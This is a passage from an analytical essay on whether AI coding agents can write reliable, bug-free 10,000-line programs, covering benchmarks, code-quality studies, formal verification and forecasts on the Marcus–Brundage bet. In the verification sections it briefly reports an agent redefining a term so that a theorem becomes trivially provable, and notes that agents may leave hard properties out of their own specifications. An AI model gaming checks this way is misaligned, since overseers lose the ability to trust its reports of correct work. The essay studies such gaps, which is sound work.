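The number of hidden tests also limits how much a perfect score can prove. Suppose a program passes all of its 2,000 tests, 680 of them hidden. Only the hidden tests are independent evidence, because the agent could keep revising the program until it passed the visible ones. Dividing 3 by 680 gives 95% confidence that the program fails on fewer than about 1 in 230 inputs like those in the hidden tests.

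Test writers often pick awkward cases on purpose. If they did so here, the program probably does better in ordinary use than on the tests. They may also have overlooked a whole feature, and then the program could do much worse in use than on the tests.

An agent wrote ProgramBench's tests after studying the original program and its source code. Each test had to pass on the original and fail on a dummy program. This ensures that the expected answer matches the original's behaviour and that the test checks something, but many faulty programs might still pass it. Vetto lists duplicate tests among the problems it tried to reduce. If 50 tests check nearly the same thing, one bug can fail all 50, while a bug elsewhere fails one or none. Vetto has an interest in finding such flaws because it is promoting its own version of the benchmark, but duplicates would clearly distort the share of tests passed.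 They have less effect on whether a program passes them all.

Memory may also have helped the agents, since all but a few of the original programs are public and the models have probably seen much of their code in training. Epoch tested how well the models remembered the programs. Agents rebuilt several that they did not seem to remember, and failed to rebuild some that they did. Epoch concludes that memory does not explain most of the results, though it can't rule out that memory helped. This is reasonable, but memory still complicates the coding criterion. Marcus excluded code glued together from existing libraries, and reproducing a library from memory is rather similar, even if the agent doesn't technically use the library.

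### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also be too strict, which makes agents look worse than they are. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks that use hidden tests to check whether an agent has fixed a fault or added a feature in an existing project. OpenAI audited both in 2026 and found many tests that reject correct solutions or are broken in other ways.

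OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so an agent that solved everything correctly might have scored only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would push scores up. A model with a higher score may therefore be better at programming, or may only remember more of the answers.

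Whole-program benchmarks have some protection against unfair tests, because the original program passes every test by definition and the agent can run it to find out what it does. But the tests require identical output, which most users would not. If the original prints "unknown option" after a mistyped command and the new program prints "option not recognised", the new program fails the test, though a user would hardly notice the difference. Some of the programs that passed 99% of MirrorCode's tests may therefore have no fault that anyone would report as a bug.

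Failures of this kind may not be the majority. In the gotree example, the failed test was of a command that changes data, and a biologist relying on that command would want the right answer. Someone has to check each failure to tell whether it is a bug.

### Code that passes but that maintainers would refuse

Open-source projects have maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. METR has compared their judgement with the results of automatic tests and found that much of the code that passes the tests is not code they would accept. Maintainers care about whether the change is readable, whether it comes with tests and instructions, and whether it fits the rest of the project. Tests of a program's behaviour can't measure most of this. (METR's better-known time horizons don't measure it either, since they show how long a task agents can complete and not how good the code is.)

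A commercial benchmark gives a sense of how large the difference can be. Senior SWE-Bench, from the company Snorkel, has a basic solve rate and a stricter "tasteful" one, which also takes account of the design and quality of the code. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives both for four models:

| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
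| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 is well ahead on the basic rate but last on the tasteful rate. Taste is partly a matter of opinion, so the exact tasteful rates mean less than the test results. Still, for every model, more than a third of the apparent successes don't count as tasteful.

Maintainers' rejections are only partly relevant to the coding criterion, because Marcus did not ask for elegant code and an ugly program can be free of bugs. Rejecting a change for its variable names has no bearing on either bet, but a maintainer who rejects it because it breaks another feature that the tests don't cover has found a bug. A fair comparison would have to separate these two kinds of objection. Ugly code tends to cause bugs later, when somebody changes it, but the criterion covers only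 the program as the AI delivers it.

### How the results bear on the coding criterion

On the working-program reading, agents can already write some programs of the required size. The rebuilt gotree passed all but one of 2,001 tests, and the CommonMark program apparently passed all of its tests. The original programs are each more than 15,000 lines long, and Marcus requires 10,000. The agents also worked alone and without downloaded libraries, so two objections to the showcase projects don't apply here.

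The human-parity reading is harder to judge, because nobody has given a human team the same tasks. The original program can't serve as the human competitor because its output is the answer key. It scores 100% even where it has bugs, and an agent that fixed one of those bugs would lose a mark. A team of engineers rebuilding gotree from its documentation might well fail a few of the 2,001 tests too. They probably wouldn't do much better than the agent, but that is a guess.

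The strict reading gets the least support, since even a perfect score leaves room for bugs in untested places.

None of these results amounts to "reliably", at least for the models of June. If judges required 20 successes out of 20, as Marcus and Brundage proposed for mathematical proofs, a model with a 56% chance on each program would pass about once in 100,000 tries. The actual chance depends almost entirely on which programs are chosen. Opus 4.7 might have passed with 20 small utilities, but a single large program in the set would probably have made it fail. Programs of 10,000 to 20,000 lines lie between these extremes, and the evidence for them is a few successes and near misses.

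The benchmarks also leave out much of what makes ordinary software difficult to write. Adamczewski says that MirrorCode's tasks are very precisely specified and that the AI "really knows absolutely everything the program has to do". By contrast, a shopkeeper who orders a program may not have decided what should happen when a customer returns half an order. Neither MirrorCode nor ProgramBench includes a user who can answer questions, change her mind or complain that the program isn't what she meant.

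These tests cover only part of design. The agent has to work out how to organise the code, which is an achievement in a program of 16,000 lines. But somebody else has already decided which commands the program has, what each one does and what the user sees. All the programs run from the command line, so the agents never have to build a graphical interface that a non-expert can use.

There is some evidence that models do worse on less tidy work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tried six models on real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The tasks didn't involve writing 10,000-line programs, so the result can't be compared directly with MirrorCode's 56%. But a shopkeeper's request probably has more in common with everyday office work than with a program whose every output is already known.

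## How many bugs remain in agent-written code, and can proofs remove them?

The large studies of 2025 and 2026 don't give a defect density for agent-written programs, so there is no good figure to compare with the 1 to 25 known errors per thousand lines of ordinary human software. They suggest that AI-written code isn't dramatically worse than human code but is still far from bug-free. Formal verification can rule out many of the remaining bugs, and agents have become surprisingly good at it. But a proof only shows that a program matches its formal specification, and somebody first has to write a specification that captures what the user wants.

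### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence from everyday work comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before accepting them. After ten months, the developers had roughly doubled their output, and the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

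He and colleagues studied 196,212 pull requests and found that the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. It also didn't rise for individual developers after they started using AI. If the AI's changes had been much buggier than human ones, developers would probably have undone more of them. In the week or two after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature.

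He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They are right to be cautious, because a revert rate is a weak measure of bugs. A bug affects it only if somebody notices the bug, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change. Suppose an agent's edit makes a shop's program charge the wrong delivery fee on orders with vouchers. If a customer complains three months later, other changes will depend on that edit, so a developer will probably correct the fee in a new pull request, which counts as a bug fix and not a revert. If no customer complains, the bug won't be counted at all.

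The share of pull requests that are reverted can also fall while the number of reverts rises. At the usage levels of April 2026, reverts per developer had grown 1.4 times, while pull requests had grown 1.8 times and bug fixes 2.6 times. The company's records don't show whether each fix repaired a fault in new AI-written code or cleared an old one from the backlog.

In the study, AI-labelled pull requests were about 6 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, meaning that developers less often used AI to undo an earlier change. This figure doesn't show how often the AI's own changes were later undone.

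The share of pull requests that any human reviewed also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic reviewers took over much of the work. Human review has also declined at companies that develop AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where human reviewers typically looked at a smaller share of AI-assisted changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, they wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes, and 46% as many on other changes, as they had written on changes in early 2024. When people review less, a flat revert rate could mean that there are no more bugs than before, or that people are missing more of them.

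### The same function, written twice

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) directly compared human and AI versions of the same code, using 787,562 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C. They collected the human-written functions from more than 34,000 open-source projects and gave the short description attached to each one to AI models, which wrote their own versions. They then ran static analysers, tools that look for suspicious patterns in code without running it, on both versions.

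The AI versions were about half as long. Their typical faults were simple and repetitive, such as parameters that the function never used, while the human versions had more of the problems that build up in old, much-edited code. The security results depended on the language. In Python and Java, the AI versions had more security warnings, and more severe ones. In C, where programmers manage memory themselves, the human versions had more of the severe warnings about memory. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) had earlier found more high-risk vulnerabilities in AI code, but it covered only Python and Java.

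A warning may point to something harmless, such as an unused parameter, and many bugs cause no warning. For example, an analyser without the shop's rules would not flag the mistake with free shipping at exactly £50. The models also wrote one function at a time from a brief description. A coding agent that can read the rest of the project and run tests should do better.

Improta and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. The analysers reported defects in about two thirds of its solutions and security problems in about a third. The researchers had chosen the tasks from those that had produced the most problems before, so the rates for typical functions are probably lower.

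Whole programs give attackers more to exploit. *BaxBench* (2025) tests whether models can write website backends, the parts that run on the server and handle things like logins and orders. It has 392 tasks, made by combining 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. Even the best of the 11 models tested rarely wrote a backend that was both correct and secure. These models are now more than a year and a half old, so the result is a poor guide to what current agents can do, but it shows why ordinary tests are not enough. A login page can work for every customer who types the right password and still let in a stranger who types something the programmer didn't foresee.

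### Old flaws in human code

Well-known software written by people also contains serious bugs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Shellshock, a security flaw in Bash, a program that came with the Unix operating system. The flaw went unnoticed for 25 years, although huge numbers of people used Bash and anyone could read its code.

In 2026 AI systems began to find flaws that years of human review had missed. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer's blog post, argues that the cost of finding security bugs is falling fast, and that most existing software was not built to withstand so much scrutiny. Its example is a memory error in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, that a Claude agent found over a weekend. The error affected every version of Lean 4 released until then.

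This weakens the idea that good human code is bug-free, since a program with no known bugs may be one that nobody has searched hard enough. It helps the AI on the human-parity reading, because a thorough search would also find more bugs in the human team's program. But it makes the bet harder for the AI to win on the strict reading, because anyone who doubts that a 10,000-line program is bug-free can now have several agents search it for a few days, and they need to find only one bug.

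### What a proof involves

The goal of formal verification is to show that a program has no bugs. A simple bank program from *Vero*, a benchmark of verified programs (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), can illustrate its four parts.

1. **A specification**, written in a formal language. One requirement for the bank is that, for every account number and every ledger, if the account doesn't exist yet, creating it gives it a balance of zero.
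2. **A program**, which includes the code that creates accounts.
3. **A proof** that the program meets the specification. It covers every possible ledger at once, just as a school proof that two even numbers have an even sum covers all even numbers without trying them.
4. **A checker**, a fairly small program that confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones.

Machine-checked proof suits language models because nobody has to trust the author of the proof. If a model invents a step, the checker rejects it and the model can try again, so its mistakes don't accumulate as they do in LeCun's formula. A proof also rules out bugs that no test exposes, as long as they violate the specification. An agent doesn't have to think of testing the bank with an unusual ledger, because the requirement covers all ledgers.

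The proof checker can also have bugs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed that Lean would accept a fake proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have fixed the flaw, and cautious users can run a proof through more than one independently written Lean checker.

### What people had proved by hand

The most famous verified program is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system. According to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), it has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly, just short of Marcus's 10,000 lines. Its proofs run to about 200,000 lines.

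The original project took about 20 person-years and produced over 100,000 lines of proof for roughly 10,000 lines of C, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026). That is about 500 lines of C per person-year, or two lines per working day. Few companies would pay for that much labor. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software mainly to the need to write proofs by hand, rather than to any weakness in the theory.

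CompCert, a verified compiler for C, is the best evidence that proofs work in practice. It took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof language Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In 2011 the Csmith project tested compilers with randomly generated C programs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that the project found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages but found some in its unverified front end.

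### How well agents write verified code

Agents have improved quickly at writing code and proving it correct, though most of the evidence concerns short programs. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues published 12,504 formal specifications and asked nine models to write code and proofs for most of them. The models solved 82% of the tasks in the Dafny language, 44% in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus work out many proof steps automatically, while in Lean the person or model writing the proof usually has to supply more of them.

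These percentages count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. The best single model solved 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines, and the success rate fell as the solutions got longer.

Ye and colleagues set a harder test in August 2026. They based 43 small Lean projects on real software and gave agents the data types, the name and type of each function, and the specifications. The agents had 90 minutes to write all the code and prove that it met every specification. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, though it was often still writing proofs when time ran out.

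As in MirrorCode, finishing most of a project was much easier than finishing all of it. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 63% of the projects. Of its 16 unfinished projects, nine had more than ten specifications left, and these often depended on the same general facts, which the agent had failed to discover.

The programs were also tiny by Marcus's standard. GPT-5.5's median project had 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof, or about 17 lines of proof per line of code. At that ratio, a 10,000-line program would need about 170,000 lines of proof, close to the 200,000 for seL4. It could need more, because larger programs have more parts that affect one another.

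Newer models do very well on single proofs. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) gave ordinary coding agents 100 tasks from existing Lean projects, each requiring a proof of one property. With models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents solved 93 to 100 of them, or 82 to 89 under a stricter rule about which assumptions a proof may use. Lwin works for a company and was promoting his own system, but these agents did not use it, so he had little reason to exaggerate their scores. The results show that agents can now fill in almost any single missing proof of this kind, but the tasks did not test whether agents can verify a whole program.

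Results depend heavily on the language and the tools. VeriContest, a benchmark published in May 2026, uses Verus and problems from programming contests. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded on only 13.95% of the benchmark's proof tasks, even when given the specification and a correct program. The benchmark also tests whether models can write the specification, program and proof from an ordinary description, which is much closer to the coding criterion and presumably harder.

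### The largest verified programs that AI has written

Proof length no longer seems to be the main obstacle. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that Claude Code agents verified xv6, a small operating system kernel used for teaching, in 1.6 million lines of Rocq. This is eight times the length of the seL4 proofs. But people wrote the kernel long before that, so it can't count as an AI-written program.

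The largest body of AI-written code claimed to be verified may be a collection of textbook algorithms. *APAS-VERUS* (Milnes, 2026) describes using AI to write all 121 algorithm variants from a textbook in Rust, 81 of them parallel, and then verifying them in Verus. Slides from the Topos Institute list 45,485 lines of source code for the Rust version, excluding tests. That is well over 10,000 lines, but they make up separate algorithms rather than one program. Milnes, an expert who could correct the AI, also worked alongside it throughout.

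The best-tested example is lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's core developers, ran the project for two months in early 2026, and Claude Code contributed about 660 working sessions, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). According to slides from Lean (2026), the AI did the conversion autonomously. The main theorem is that compressing any data up to a size limit and then decompressing it returns exactly the original.

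*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a sceptical programmer then tried to break lean-zip. The Claude agent doing the testing might have given up early if it had known the code was verified, so the programmer first removed the theorems and documentation. The agent fed the program random and deliberately malformed files about 105 million times. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which had no theorems. This part relied on the size recorded in a file without checking it, so a tiny file with an enormous recorded size could make it crash. The other was the error in Lean itself, on which every Lean program depends.

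Both bugs lay outside the proofs, as in CompCert. This is encouraging for formal verification, but such bugs can still crash a user's program, so lean-zip fails on the strict reading of "bug-free."

Other projects are smaller or needed more guidance. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) describes a verified compiler that one developer and Claude Code built from scratch in 34 days, relying on ordinary tests to catch the obvious bugs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) mentions another project in which agents produced 10,000 lines. That matches Marcus's number, but it includes the proofs and covers separate examples. Agents have also written and verified an interpreter for a simple processor in half an hour, with no human help after the requirements, but its verified part has fewer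 than 2,000 lines.

None of these is clearly a single program of more than 10,000 lines that an AI both wrote from an ordinary description and completely verified. Still, Marcus's 2022 remark that deep learning lacked the tools to write verifiable code is badly out of date.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes agents writing and verifying security software, estimates that this kind of assurance has become about 20 to 40 times cheaper. If the same saving applied to seL4, its 20 person-years of work would fall to between 6 and 12 person-months. That is still more than the ten person-weeks that Marcus and Brundage suggested for each task, but much closer to it.

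### A sorting program that loses everything

Even a complete proof would leave a problem for the coding criterion, which starts from ordinary language. Suppose that a shopkeeper asks for a program that puts a list of prices in order. An agent translates this into a formal specification: in the output, no price may come before a smaller one. In symbols, for all positions *i* < *j*,

output[*i*] ≤ output[*j*]

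The agent then writes a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list. The one-line proof is that an empty list has no two prices, so no two prices are in the wrong order. The checker correctly accepts the proof, because the program meets the specification even though it loses all of the shopkeeper's prices.

The obvious repairs don't work either. The table shows what a program could still return for the prices 3, 1 and 3.

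| The specification requires | An output that it allows |
|---|---|
| Prices in order | An empty list |
| Prices in order, and as many as before | 0, 0, 0 |
| The same, and every price from the input appears | 1, 1, 3 |
| Prices in order, and each price appears as often as in the input | 1, 3, 3 |

Only the last specification forces the right answer. It adds that, for every price *x*,

count(*x*, output) = count(*x*, input)

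This is easy to miss. The output 1, 1, 3 has the right length and contains every price in the input, but it has a 1 where there should be a second 3.

Even this may not be what the shopkeeper wants. If she is sorting whole orders by price and two customers have each spent £20, she may expect the earlier order to come first. The specification allows either order to come first, and she may not have mentioned her preference because it seemed obvious.

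A real agent is unlikely to forget to rule out lost prices, because sorting is a standard example and it has seen the correct specification many times. The danger is greater with rules specific to one business. But experts make the same kind of mistake. One task that Bursuc and colleagues used requires a heap, a structure for storing items, and a proof that removing the items one by one gives a sorted list. If that were the whole specification, a heap that threw away every item would pass.

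In a sample of successful solutions, about 9% were judged to have specifications that were too weak, and another 15% to have poor translations from another language. These rates come from the automatic translation of thousands of tasks, so somebody working carefully on one program should do much better. But a large program has many requirements. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 200 requirements right, independently of the others, it has only about a 13% chance of getting them all right.

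### Mistakes that pass the proof

*The Prover Is the Judge* describes a similar mistake in security software. An agent writing code for SSH, a standard way for computers to connect securely, swapped two fields in the calculation of the encryption keys. Every proof went through, and two computers could begin a connection. But the connection failed when the program sent its first encrypted message to OpenSSH, the most common implementation. The proofs were correct, but nobody had specified the order of the fields. The developers found the mistake only because they tested the program with another one that already worked, which a shopkeeper with a new program can't do.

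The main theorem about lean-zip, which is also the one people quote most often, has a similar gap. On its own, it doesn't guarantee that the program compresses anything, because a program that left files unchanged in both directions would also return them intact. The project has other proofs about the compression method and passed zlib's tests, so lean-zip does compress files.

Specifications often omit speed, too. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. The replacements gave correct answers and met every specification, but a shopkeeper might still call it a bug if a program took an hour to find one order among 100,000.

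A specification's meaning can also change while its text stays the same. Lwin gives the example of a theorem that a number is the greatest in a set. If an agent redefines "greatest" to mean only "belongs to the set", the theorem reads as before but is much easier to prove. His system looks for such changes by comparing definitions, and a second agent reviews each proof. These checks protect a specification from tampering but don't correct errors that were already in it.

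Machines can catch some bad specifications. Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that no program could meet a specification, or that several specifications contradicted one another. This exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. The method would not have helped with the sorting program, because many programs meet its weak specification. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that showing a specification can be met doesn't show that it matches what its writers intended.

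They also found that the hardest properties to prove were those requiring the output to account for everything in the input, the kind the sorting example left out. Agents failed to prove 47.1% of them. An agent that writes its own specification may therefore leave such properties out, either by accident or because it is stuck on the proof. Whoever judges its program should read the specification at least as carefully as the proof.

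There is a good argument that this is still progress, because a specification is often shorter than the program, which leaves less to check. The simplest specification of seL4 has about 3,000 lines, compared with 10,000 lines of C. Reviewers can concentrate on the specification, but they have to be able to read it. Kernels and compilers also suit formal specification unusually well, because experts can say exactly what they should do. It is much harder to state formally that a booking page should be clear to a first-time visitor.

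The shopkeeper can't read a formal specification, so the agent would have to explain its consequences to her in ordinary language. It could ask, for instance, whether the earlier of two £20 orders should come first. Her answers would improve the specification, but she would only catch mistakes in the situations the agent asked about.

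## What do the bettors and forecasters say now?

Forecasters have disagreed with Marcus about code since 2022, and by September 2025 they gave a 95% chance that AI would meet the coding criterion before 2030. But they expected him to win his bet with Brundage, because it requires much more than code. Marcus now presents coding agents as proof that he was right about how to build AI.

### The forecasts about code

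Metaculus users leaned towards Musk's side from the start, judging by the five questions Matthew Barnett had posted. Two weeks after Marcus's letter, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that anyone with a spare $500,000 could expect to make some money by taking that side. At even money, that is true whenever the chance of winning is above 50%.

Wadhwa and Marcus mentioned that people were wondering aloud which of the five tasks AI would manage first. By autumn 2024 forecasters had a fairly clear answer, as two of the question pages show, Barnett's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* and Barnett's *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions*:

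| Task, in Marcus's order | Chance that AI does it before 2030 |
|---|---|
| Follow a film | 99% |
| Answer questions about a novel | 99% |
| Cook in any kitchen | 27% |
| **Coding criterion** | 88% |
| Convert mathematical proofs | 83% |

The forecasters agreed with Marcus's order, from easiest to hardest, except for the cook, whom they put last.

Their 96% chance that AI would do more than two of the five says little about code. If the five results are independent, the figures in the table imply a chance of about 98%. If AI were certain to fail the coding task, the chance would still be about 86%, because the film and the novel would almost certainly succeed and AI would then need only the proofs or the cooking. (This ignores Marcus's later rule that a single system must do all three tasks.)

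The forecast for code soon reached 90%. That figure appears on a page from about October 2024, next to an older question by a user called Anthony, *Reliable automatic coding of described rules by 2030?*, which got only 63%. The older question's tags include the card games Hearthstone and Magic: The Gathering, so it probably asked whether AI could turn the written rules of such games into working code. That sounds easier than the coding criterion. But the question had already closed to new forecasts, so the 63% may be much older than the 90%.

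In September 2025, the forecast for the coding criterion was 95%, with 237 forecasters. It appears beside LordNPython's question about longer programs, which Metaculus annulled.

The 95% is hard to interpret without knowing how strictly forecasters expected the question to be judged. The question's title includes both "reliably" and "bug-free". If those words are read strictly, 95% looks much too high, so most of the forecasters presumably expected a more lenient verdict.

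The Manifold version of the question, which requires only human parity, should therefore have a higher probability, but in July 2025 it was at 80%. Part of the gap may exist because long-running questions tie up traders' play money. Buying at 80 in July 2025 and collecting 100 at the end of 2029 earns about 5% a year, and many traders would rather bet on something that pays sooner. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten, apparently one of Manifold's developers, acknowledged this problem in 2022. The two sites also have different users, so a gap of 15 points isn't very surprising.

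Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided the tasks are easy and cheap to check and don't need many new ideas. For a 90% success rate on such tasks, it forecasts a limit more like hours or days, though this depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

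A program of 10,000 lines falls between those limits. Epoch AI estimated that rebuilding gotree, which has about 16,000 lines, would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. If the Redwood forecast is right, an agent at the end of 2026 could write such a program in most attempts but would still fail more than one time in ten. A judge would have to decide whether that counts as "reliably".

### Why forecasters also expect Marcus to beat Brundage

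In January 2025, Metaculus users gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning his bet with Brundage. Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* gives another 2025 figure of 85.5%. These figures seem odd at first, because many of the same people were probably forecasting that AI would write bug-free programs, read novels and convert proofs.

Some of the difference comes from the deadlines, since the Marcus–Brundage bet ends two years earlier than the questions about the individual tasks. But most of it probably comes from the three prize-winning feats, because Brundage needs AI to achieve at least one of them to win.

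Suppose AI has a 10% chance of achieving each prize-winning feat by the end of 2027 and a 90% chance of doing each of the seven other tasks, including the coding task. If the results are independent, Brundage's chance of winning is only 14%. The table shows his chance under other assumptions.

| Chance of each of the seven other tasks | Chance of each prize-winning feat | Brundage wins |
|---|---|---|
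| 90% | 10% | 14% |
| 95% | 10% | 20% |
| 100% | 10% | 27% |
| 90% | 20% | 27% |

Someone can therefore be almost sure that AI will meet the coding criterion and still bet on Marcus. In the first row, raising that chance alone from 90% to 100% would add only about 1.5 percentage points to Brundage's chance of winning.

The results aren't fully independent, because an AI that could write a great novel would probably be good at most of the other tasks too. This probably helps Brundage somewhat. But 90% may be too high for some of the seven. A commenter discussing the bet at Astral Codex Ten thought that AI was still poor at spotting the issues in a legal problem, because it didn't realise which further facts it had to find out. The same weakness would hurt a coding agent that has to work out what to ask a shopkeeper.

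At least one of these forecasts is more than a year old, and AI has since advanced quickly in some areas. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), a forecaster checked ten predictions about AI that they had made in January 2026. By 13 August, AI was well ahead of the predictions for mathematics. Several systems had earned perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal checkers accepted. That is good news for Brundage on the proof-conversion task, though finding a new proof isn't the same as converting an arbitrary old one.

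The evidence on games is less clear. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps, and a Fable model finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. But both games are old and players have described them in great detail online, while the bet requires an AI to learn the basics of almost any new game within minutes or hours.

AI writing seems to be lagging. The same forecaster thought that agents still wrote poorly and that no AI had yet made a text adventure as good as the best human ones. A scientific discovery therefore looks like Brundage's most plausible route to a prize-winning feat. But the terms require a paradigm-shifting discovery, and answering a dozen obscure questions in mathematics probably wouldn't qualify. The forecaster also thought that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, so the estimate of Brundage's chances, 14.5% to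 17%, may now be somewhat too low.

### An estimate of 250 lines

Some people who used AI for programming every day were far more pessimistic than the Metaculus forecasters, including Logan Zoellner, who created the Manifold question about a 2,000-line program. In spring 2025 he estimated that the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could consistently write about 250 lines. Beyond that it made basic syntax errors, ignored instructions and repeated mistakes it had already fixed. He doubted that even a very careful prompt could get him past 500 lines.

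He thought that GPT-3.5 could barely write more than one or two lines, that GPT-4 managed about 50 when it came out in 2023, and that models had reached 250 two years later. Going from 50 to 250 lines in two years is one doubling about every ten months. At that pace, models would reach 2,000 lines, three doublings from 250, in late 2027 and 10,000 around the end of 2029, almost exactly Marcus's deadline in the Musk offer.

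Carlini's agents wrote their 100,000-line compiler less than a year after this estimate. The two aren't quite comparable, because Zoellner was describing what he got from a single prompt, while Carlini's agents could test and repair their code for two weeks. A trader had already raised this point in the comments. He thought he had produced projects of around 1,000 lines in one go with a coding agent, four times Zoellner's figure, and that 2,000 was probably possible. Zoellner invited him to submit a prompt that worked, and said that whenever he tried a new model on such a task himself, he needed hours of back-and-forth to get something acceptable.

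In December 2025 traders gave the question a 12% chance of resolving "yes". That is weak evidence about how long a program AI could write, because an agent could have written a good 2,000-line booking system and still failed the question's other conditions. The program had to combine the output of several leading AI models, at least one of them less than 30 days old. It also needed a database, several user interfaces and several processes running at once. Zoellner ruled out prompts refined through extensive back-and-forth with the model.

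Still, his estimate shows the risk of extrapolating from what a model can write in one attempt. The line count rose much faster once agents could run their programs and fix their mistakes.

### How Marcus and others scored 2025

Marcus predicted that no single system would "solve more than 4" of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of 2025. He added that he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. In September 2025, traders put the chance that AI would solve more than four that year at 28%, according to Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*.

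At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote, "No system solved more than 4 (or maybe any) of the Marcus-Brundage tasks." He also wrote that agents hadn't proved reliable, despite the hype. By his own count, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for the year were correct.

Jessica Taylor, who scores other people's AI predictions every year, rated his forecast about the tasks correct in *2025 in AI predictions*. She thought AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task, but not four of the ten.

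Marcus's forecast was fairly safe, though, because it would have been right even if AI had met the coding criterion and done three other tasks. He didn't assess each task in his verdict, and his phrase "or maybe any" leaves open whether he thought AI had solved one. Taylor's verdict implies that AI hadn't met the coding criterion, since she was prepared to consider a pass only on reading, but she gives no separate reasons for code.

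Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI. She warned that this doesn't show everybody was too optimistic, because people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect a lot. She marked her own 2023 prediction wrong for underestimating language models. She had expected AI to still fail at simple word puzzles like one she had set.

Taylor also rated a 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. She called it false "in the relevant sense" and said that the number of lines was not a relevant metric. The 10,000 lines in Marcus's coding criterion are not a relevant metric on their own either, so the criterion depends mostly on the words "reliably" and "bug-free".

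Brundage was still very optimistic in 2025. The predictions Taylor collected include his very rough guess of "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027". If he is right, he should win the bet easily. But Taylor also recorded his fear that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, would arrive in 2025, and she rated that as likely false. One such miss is weak evidence about code, but it suggests he may expect things a bit too soon.

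Marcus predicted at the end of 2025 that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He also expected his predictions for 2026 to be less accurate than the previous year's because researchers had become more open to new approaches. He welcomed this change and thought it could lead to genuine progress.

All these verdicts predate the compiler, the Bun port and the MirrorCode results of June 2026, so they are out of date on what coding agents can do. They also have no official standing, because only the panel can settle the bet, and Marcus and Brundage name no judges in their published terms.

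### Does Claude Code prove Marcus right?

In April 2026 Marcus, who had criticised language models for years, called Claude Code the single biggest advance in AI since the language model. He credited its neurosymbolic design rather than language models themselves. A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network, which learns from examples, with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules. Marcus had argued for such combinations for 25 years, and he called it a massive vindication.

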